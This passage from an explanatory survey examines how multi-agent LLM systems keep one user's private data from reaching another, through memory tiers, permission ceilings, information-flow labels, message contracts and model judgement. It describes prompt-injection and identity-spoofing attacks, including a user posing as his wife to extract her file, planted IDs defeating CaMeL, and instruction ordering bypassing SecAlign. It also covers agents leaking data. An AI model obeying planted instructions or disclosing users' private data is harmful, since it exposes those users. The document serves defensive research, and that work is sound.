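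The rule separates people with different permissions, but Ana and Ben have the same ones. Both may use the records agent, and the agent may read the medical files, so the rule would let it use a note about Ana while serving Ben. To protect Ana, the write policy must put the note in a private tier of memory that only she can use, not in the shared tier.

In one experiment, Rezazadeh and colleagues gradually granted permissions to five users and then withdrew them. Accuracy rose and fell with access, and according to the records, users reached only the agents and resources they were allowed. The experiment tested whether the graphs controlled new calls. It didn't measure whether answers drawn from memory disclosed anything, and the researchers warn that the language models in the framework can still cause policy breaches.

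Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MAP-Graph*, later tested an adapted version of Collaborative Memory on 2,700 invented tasks. It let through 43% of the observed attempts to read forbidden items, compared with 100% for a shared memory without checks. A system that checked only each item's own permissions let through exactly the same share as the adapted version, which suggests that both have the same weakness. When an agent summarises a private item, the summary may not carry the restriction. Wang and colleagues' own system lets a reader see a summary only if that reader may see all its sources, much as Liu's does, and it blocked every observed attempt. They ran each method once and didn't reproduce Collaborative Memory in full, so the 43% is weak evidence about the original.

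Their trial also shows that measuring only task success can miss a leak. When they removed the permission filter, task success rose from 95.0% to 96.0%, while the share of attempted forbidden reads that succeeded rose from 0% to 100%. The agents did better because they had more material, and a later check stopped most harmful actions.

A filter also depends on correct labels. *AIM* (Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that keeps all users' memories in one index and applies the filter inside the search, which avoids the loss of recall. An item is available if it is public or belongs to the person asking. A language model decides which items are public, and in tests with 93 simulated users, its labels were right 96.0% of the time. If the model wrongly marks Ana's prescription as public, even a working filter will return it to Ben.

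### A ceiling on an agent's permissions

The designs so far mostly concern which user's data an agent can read. An agent can also have too much access to data that its user is entitled to see. Dr Weiss may open and change any patient's file, but an assistant that only arranges appointments does not need that access.

Snowflake, which sells a cloud database, has a feature for this. By default, an agent that acts for a user inherits all of that user's permissions. Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents* describes a ceiling that lowers them. While an agent is active,

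effective permissions = user's permissions ∩ ceiling

An administrator can set the ceiling for a whole account or for individual users, a user can restrict a single chat, and an application can attach a ceiling to a login token. Nobody can raise the ceiling from within the session. If the ceiling covers only the calendar, the assistant can't open Ana's file, even though Dr Weiss could. Because the agent has only the permissions that fall within both the ceiling and its user's own permissions, it can't use any permission that the user lacks, which rules out the basic confused deputy.

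The documentation lists several exceptions. The ceiling an administrator has set applies only if Snowflake recognises that an agent is active, and an agent that connects with an ordinary key pair or personal access token may not trigger it. Blocking a powerful role doesn't remove permissions that the user's main role inherits from it. Some stored procedures (programs kept in the database) run with their owner's permissions and can change data even when the agent may only read it. The confused deputy problem can therefore recur when an agent calls such a procedure.

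### Where identifiers must come from

All these designs, like Liu's rule, fail if the harness has the wrong user.

Suppose the records agent has a tool called `search_notes` that takes a user ID and a query, and the model fills in both. Ben writes, "I'm Ana, using my husband's account." If the model acts on this claim, it calls the tool with the ID `ana`. The access check confirms that Ana may read her own file, and the tool returns it. The check is ordinary code outside the model, but it relies on an ID that the model supplied under Ben's influence.

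Better training would make this mistake rarer without ruling it out. As *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* argues, an attacker can imitate any text meant to show who is speaking. The paper proposes that the model only suggest actions and that ordinary code decide whether to allow them, using an identity and session scope the model can't change. At the clinic, `search_notes` should take only the query. The harness would add the user and tenant from the verified login, so the model would have no field for entering `ana`. When the booking agent passes work to the records agent, the harness has to pass on the same identity.

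Identifiers from a browser need the same care. AgentCore checks that a session ID has the right format, but not that it belongs to the caller. Suppose the clinic's server contacts AgentCore under one identity for all patients and accepts the session ID that each browser sends. Ben could then use Ana's session ID to reach the session in her virtual machine, as with the flaw in MCP's Python kit, even though the virtual machines would still be perfectly isolated from each other. AWS tells its customers to derive session IDs and user IDs from the user's login on their own server.

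AWS describes a separate identity for each user or tenant as the strongest control. However, AWS checks whether an identity may call a particular deployed agent, not whether it may use a particular session. Separate identities for the 20 clinics would therefore probably keep their sessions apart only if each clinic had its own deployed agent. Either way, they would help investigate a leak, because AWS's logs record the caller's identity next to the session ID. If the company uses one identity for everyone, the log entry for Ben's message in Ana's session will look just like the entries for her own messages.

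## Trials of data labels, filtering and the model's own judgement

Access checks can keep Ana's diagnosis away from agents that don't need it. The billing agent does need it, because her insurer won't pay a claim without one. Once the diagnosis is in that agent's context, a yes-or-no access check can't stop the agent from mentioning it in an e-mail to the front desk. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes the same problem for an agent that needs a secret key to upload a program but should send the key to only one address.

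Developers have tried labelling data and checking the labels with ordinary code, filtering what agents send and store, and relying on the model's own judgement about what to withhold.

### A label's path from the file to the claim

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that gives each piece of data two labels. One lists who may read the data, and the other records whether it comes from a trusted source. Suppose the clinic uses such a system, and Dr Weiss asks for a claim to Ana's insurer.

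1. The records agent looks up Ana's diagnosis. The lookup tool returns it with a list of permitted readers: Ana, Dr Weiss and the insurer.
2. The records agent sends the diagnosis to the billing agent, and the harness sends the label with it.
3. The billing agent also opens the clinic's fee agreement, which Dr Weiss, the insurer and the accountant may read. Its context now mixes the two documents, so the harness keeps only the readers they have in common, Dr Weiss and the insurer.
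4. The model writes the claim. Nobody can tell which parts of the context shaped the text, so the claim gets the label of the whole context.
5. Before the claim goes out, ordinary code compares its recipients, R, with its permitted readers, S. It sends the claim only if R ⊆ S. The insurer passes this check, but the front desk doesn't.

The trust label spreads in a similar way, since one untrusted item makes the whole context untrusted. If the billing agent has read an e-mail from a stranger, the code can block it from making a payment, because the e-mail might contain planted instructions.

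FIDES can also keep a value out of the context by storing it in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. The model can put `#diagnosis_0` in the claim form without reading the diagnosis, and code fills it in when the tool runs. If the model needs to know something about the hidden text, a second model without tools reads it and can answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit, which is too little to hold planted instructions, so a developer can apply looser rules to it.

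CaMeL, another system from 2025, is stricter. Its plan can't depend on anything the tools return during the task, as Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. One model plans from the user's request alone, and a second model without tools processes outside text. An e-mail therefore can't add a step to the plan. But CaMeL also can't carry out a request such as "do whatever is on today's list", because the steps depend on what the list contains.

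### No successful attacks, but fewer finished tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 36 goals for attackers, who plant instructions in material the agent will read. With GPT-4o, a plain agent carried out the attacker's goal 152 times, while no attack succeeded against FIDES with its checks. Without the final check, FIDES allowed 21 attacks, so hiding text helped but wasn't enough alone.

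The next table gives the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, without checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Plain, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Many banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the trust rule is meant to prevent. In the travel tasks, GPT-4o had trouble working with variables. Switching to OpenAI's o1, which reasons better, raised FIDES's score on those tasks from 41% to 68%, so part of the performance loss should shrink as models improve.

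According to Kolluri and colleagues, systems such as FIDES and CaMeL lose up to 30% in task completion on AgentDojo. Both aim to rule out planted instructions by design, provided that the labels and policies are right. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, found a way around CaMeL's fixed plan. A homeowner asked an agent to let in their daughter, whose ID was in a recent message. An attacker added a different ID to the message, and the agent followed the correct plan but let in the attacker. A policy that accepted IDs only from trusted sources would have blocked this. However, *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) notes that CaMeL doesn't check data flows unless it has policies to apply.

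Ji and colleagues' own system, SEAgent, uses mandatory access control, in which every agent is bound by a central policy that none can waive. SEAgent labels tools, agents and databases instead of individual values. It records each message and tool call in a graph, then looks for forbidden paths. One rule blocks any path from a tool that reads highly sensitive personal data to the e-mail tool. If the records agent passed Ana's diagnosis to the billing agent, which then tried to e-mail it, SEAgent would find the path even though it runs through two agents. The rule would also stop the clinic from e-mailing Ana her own diagnosis, unless a developer added a condition about the recipient.

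No attack on SEAgent succeeded in AgentDojo, while 39.1% of attacks on an unprotected agent did. No attack on SEAgent succeeded in InjecAgent either, another set of planted instructions. On API-Bank, which tests ordinary tool use, SEAgent made 68.3% of calls correctly, compared with 73.0% for the unprotected agent. The loss was concentrated in tasks with two tools, where accuracy fell from 74.4% to 50.0%.

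These results provide little evidence about teams of agents. Ji and colleagues tested attacks between agents only through case studies, and they ran their multi-agent usefulness test without labels or policies. SEAgent also allows any path that no rule forbids, so its scores of zero depend on having a rule for each kind of attack.

A bigger limitation for scope leaks is that these security scores count only successful attacks and leave out careless disclosures. In Kolluri and colleagues' tests, an outgoing message could pass if either its context was trusted or its recipients were permitted. If the billing agent had read only the clinic's own records and sent Ana's diagnosis to Ben by mistake, the message would have passed because its context was trusted. Costa and colleagues describe a stricter policy that requires both conditions and would stop the message.

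Even that policy covers only data that the agent sends directly. If the clinic used a particular insurer's website only for depression claims, visiting the site would reveal the diagnosis even if the request didn't mention it. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean blocking nearly every outside call after an agent had read something private.

### Why labels spread

Opening the fee agreement removed Ana from the billing agent's list of permitted readers. The agent can now send the claim to her insurer but can't send Ana her own invoice, even if the invoice contains only an amount. Each further document can remove readers from the list but never add any. If the agent keeps its context for the next task, it also keeps the restrictions. Eventually it may be unable to send anything to anyone, a problem researchers call label creep.

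*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the arrangement of agents matters. The researchers simulated more than 9,000 tasks without a language model. Each simulated agent kept the strictest label it had encountered and passed it on with its messages. The researchers measured the share of tool calls that introduced or carried a sensitive label.

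Labels spread less when agents could contact each other directly, because no agent in between picked them up. In one test with five agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, routing messages through a central agent, as many systems do with an orchestrator, added about 5 percentage points to the spread compared with the best possible arrangement. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents also helped, as did adding agents, although the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. No arrangement stopped the spread completely, so a better layout isn't enough on its own. The simulation can't measure how many real tasks would fail.

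Several remedies loosen or narrow the labels:

- SEAgent clears every agent's context after each round. A model selects which earlier entries to bring back, and the graph restores the history of those entries.
- A more precise analysis identifies which inputs influenced an answer, then generates the answer again from those inputs alone. The new answer needs only their labels.
- *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests replacing yes-or-no labels with estimates of how much an output reveals about each source.
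- A person or a fixed rule can declassify data, which means deliberately allowing more people to read it. The equivalent for untrusted data is endorsement, which allows an agent to treat it as trusted for a certain purpose.

Kolluri and colleagues tested endorsement in Prudentia, an extension of FIDES. Suppose an e-mail contains ten tasks for the agent. If the agent reads the e-mail without endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and a person has to approve each task. If the person endorses the e-mail first, that single approval is enough. Prudentia also tells the model about the labels and policies so that it can account for them when planning.

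With OpenAI's o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 human decisions across its successful tasks and completed 73.2% of tasks, while FIDES needed 36.8 decisions and completed 75.7%. With o3-mini and no human help, Prudentia completed 59.1% and FIDES completed 50.1%. Asking fewer questions may also make each answer more reliable, since people who approve requests all day tend to stop reading them.

Kolluri and colleagues deliberately left out a similar option for private data. Whether to release such data depends on the situation, so they prefer that a person approve each message. For example, Ana's consent to send her diagnosis to the insurer shouldn't allow it to be shared in every later e-mail.

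### Tracing reworded text across sessions

Labels can also disappear if the harness stores a note without its label, which leaves the next session with no record of where the note came from. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, which searches an agent's logs after the agent has acted for links between information and its source. In one of the paper's examples, an agent saves a confidential revenue forecast and paraphrases it in a report three days later.

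NeuroTaint stores the source of each memory item so that the link survives a restart. When the agent does something sensitive, such as sending an e-mail, NeuroTaint compares the e-mail's wording and meaning with the earlier sources. If it finds no match, it uses a model to judge whether the agent would have taken the same action if the source had contained only neutral text. This second test can catch a source that changed the agent's decision without appearing in the message.

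The researchers built a benchmark of 400 scenarios based on 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, data from a source was supposed to influence a sensitive action. NeuroTaint found 187 of these 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. A baseline based on FIDES found 108 and raised 106 false alarms. NeuroTaint's F1 score, which accounts for both missed flows and false alarms, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for the baseline.

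The comparison puts FIDES at a disadvantage because FIDES was designed to block risky calls, not to determine whether text had travelled. The baseline treated any path from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool as evidence of a flow. On InjecAgent, which Cai and colleagues didn't design, NeuroTaint and the FIDES baseline performed almost equally. NeuroTaint can't retract an e-mail that the agent has already sent. At the clinic, it would be more useful for finding out how Ana's diagnosis reached the front desk than for preventing the leak.

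### Filters on messages and memory

*AgentSafe* (Mao, Meng and colleagues, 2025) divides each agent's memory into layers by security level. An agent may use information at level i only if its own level is at least i. A separate layer holds messages that look irrelevant or harmful. Another component checks who sent each message, using a language model to extract the identities mentioned in it.

AgentSafe also lets an agent send messages only to agents at its own level or below. This would stop a low-level booking agent from asking the records agent for a file, which is how a confused deputy attack might begin. But it reverses Bell and LaPadula's ban on writing to lower levels, so the records agent could still send Ana's diagnosis to the booking agent. Protection then depends on giving the diagnosis the right level and keeping it in the right memory layer. Levels also can't separate one patient's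 data from another's, because Ana's and Ben's diagnoses would have the same level.

Mao and colleagues tested six agents and one attacker over 50 turns of conversation. The table gives the percentage of attacks that failed in the tests about people's private lives and relationships.

| Attack | With AgentSafe, turn 5 | With AgentSafe, turn 50 | Without, turn 5 | Without, turn 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
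| Exploiting the links between agents | 80.7 | 55.2 | 34.2 | 27.9 |
| Confusing the agents about permissions | 85.9 | 82.5 | 50.3 | 55.0 |
| Interfering with stored information | 96.9 | 88.5 | 26.9 | 14.4 |
| Manipulating identities | 77.5 | 45.8 | 30.9 | 23.1 |

AgentSafe helped against every attack, but its protection against two of them fell sharply during the conversation. This may be because its checks rely on a model and on text similarity, which an attacker can keep probing. The researchers tested models up to GPT-4o and didn't measure task success, so a filter that also blocked useful messages could have scored just as well.

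Minimum-necessary communication (*MNC*; Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) limits what an agent may say about data it is allowed to know. Developers write a contract for each kind of disclosure. The contract sets out the disclosure's purpose, recipient, permitted fields and lifetime, where the data may go next, and whether an agent may store it.

For Ana's claim, the contract could let the records agent give the billing agent a diagnosis code and a treatment date, for use in this claim only. The process would work like this:

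1. The application prepares several possible messages, such as the full file, a summary, or just the code and date.
2. A validator removes messages that break the contract or don't contain enough for the claim.
3. MNC chooses the remaining message with the lowest estimated risk, here the code and date.
4. Ordinary code checks the contract again whenever the billing agent tries to forward, log or save the message.

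A stricter version keeps a running total of the risk from earlier messages. If the risk estimates are accurate, this addresses cases where individually harmless pieces of information together reveal a secret.

Xu and colleagues ran 200 scenarios on each of three small open models. They measured how much more accurately an attacker could guess a secret from the agents' internal messages than from the final output alone. The table shows the largest gain among five attackers.

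| Method | Tasks completed | Attacker's gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 37.3% | 32.6 points |
| Rewrite messages to remove private details | 32.5% | 6.3 points |
| Send only a fixed receipt | 52.8% | 3.5 points |
| MNC | 56.7% | 3.5 points |
| MNC with a running total | 47.3% | 2.6 points |

Completion may have risen under MNC because small models find a short, structured message easier to use than a full file. The fixed receipt protected the secret as well as MNC did, which means much of the initial benefit came from limiting the form of the message. The contract made more difference after the text was released. When both methods released the same text, rewriting allowed 99.9% of forbidden later uses, such as forwarding or saving, while MNC allowed 0.4%.

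MNC lowered task completion more when the recipient needed private evidence. In 400 such cases, it reduced forbidden disclosures from 58.4% to 4.2%, but task completion fell from 86.5% to 68.4%. A version that also kept a running total and could pass the private part of the work to a trusted intermediary completed 80.4% of tasks, with disclosures in 1.6% of cases. The clinic would then have to trust the intermediary with everything the agents weren't allowed to share.

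The tests of MNC included neither FIDES itself nor a frontier model. MNC also depends on developers to anticipate each task and write suitable messages for it. If every message they provide contains the diagnosis, MNC can't create one that reveals less.

### Leaving the decision to the model

Labels and contracts can only reflect distinctions that someone planned for. Suppose Ana asks the assistant to write to her employer explaining why she missed work, and she wants the letter to mention a medical appointment but not her depression. A label on her file could block the whole letter, and the developers may not have written a contract for employers. A capable model can mention the appointment and leave out the depression. If Ana later asks for shorter shifts because of her depression, the same model can include the diagnosis. No fixed list of recipients and fields would handle both letters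 unless someone updated it in between.

Instructions are also easy to add, and they sometimes work well. In Kaneko and colleagues' simulations, a single instruction removed most of the extra leakage that came with memory. Stronger models can help too. When Cai and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 mini with Claude Opus 4.6 in the agents they audited, the share of intended flows that NeuroTaint detected fell from 93.5% to 54.7%, though many flows still got through. Cai and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the stronger model avoiding unsafe steps before any data reached a sensitive tool.

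Newer models still leak data. In *PiSAs*, GPT-6 Astra working as a single agent shared about a fifth of the items that were inappropriate to share, despite a strict instruction. The effect of an instruction also varies between models. In So and colleagues' login test, a warning stopped misuse by GPT-6 Sol but not by Claude Sonnet 5. A clinic that changed models would have to test its instructions again.

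Attackers make this approach even less reliable. Some developers train models to prioritise trusted instructions over text from outside. Kolluri and colleagues cite 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues in which attacks on a combination of two such methods succeeded 100% of the time. Twelve other defences without firm guarantees were about as easy to bypass. Ji and colleagues bypassed another training method, SecAlign, by placing a guest's instruction to open the front door after the homeowner's request to read messages. The model had both people's text in one context, and training didn't reliably keep their permissions separate.

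These attacks test whether a model obeys planted instructions, not whether it protects private information when nobody is attacking. They still matter for privacy because an attacker can plant an instruction to reveal a secret. Evidence about long conversations is weaker. In Mao and colleagues' study, agents without AgentSafe resisted interference with stored information less often by turn 50, but resisted confusion about permissions slightly more often. They had already failed in many of the attacks by turn 5, and the models are now old. Current frontier models may resist attacks for longer, but that study can't show by how much.

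### Who has the last word

| Approach | What it protects | What it must trust | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels checked by code | Data sent directly to a forbidden recipient, however the model words it | The labels, the policies and the harness | Up to 30% lower task completion on AgentDojo |
| AgentSafe's filters | Memory layers and messages between agents | The security levels and a model that checks identities | Not measured |
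| MNC's contracts | What an informed agent says, and later uses of the message | The developers' contracts, possible messages and risk estimates | Completion fell from 86.5% to 68.4% when tasks needed private evidence |
| The model's judgement | Situations that nobody planned for | The model, including when someone tries to manipulate it | Small in MemJoin, where a privacy instruction didn't reduce task completion |

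A system can combine these approaches, but the result then depends on which one makes the final decision. *GIF* (2026) describes a system that estimates how much labelled text has flowed into an output, then asks a model to allow or deny the action. This can let through harmless messages that a strict label would block, but a model that misjudges the evidence can release a secret.

*SafeFlow* (2026) gives the model less power. The model can point out relevant evidence, but its explanation alone can't authorise a release. *Agent libOS* (2026) lets a model block an action or refer it for further review, but doesn't treat the model's approval as permission.

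*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes FlowSeal, in which code applies the release rules first. A separate checker then answers "SAFE" or "BLOCKED" before sensitive records go to recipients the system doesn't recognise. In Costa and colleagues' algorithm for FIDES, ordinary code checks the policy before each tool call, although the FlowSeal paper criticises FIDES for leaving all enforcement to the model.

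Cai and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 review the 203 flows that NeuroTaint had flagged and let it overrule the alarms. It correctly dismissed all 16 false alarms, but it also dismissed 8 of the 187 real flows. At the clinic, a similar reviewer could let through more of Ana's legitimate invoices, but it could occasionally let through her diagnosis too. A reviewer that could only add objections might still stop the billing agent from telling the insurer more than the claim required, and it could never approve a message to Ben that the labels forbade.
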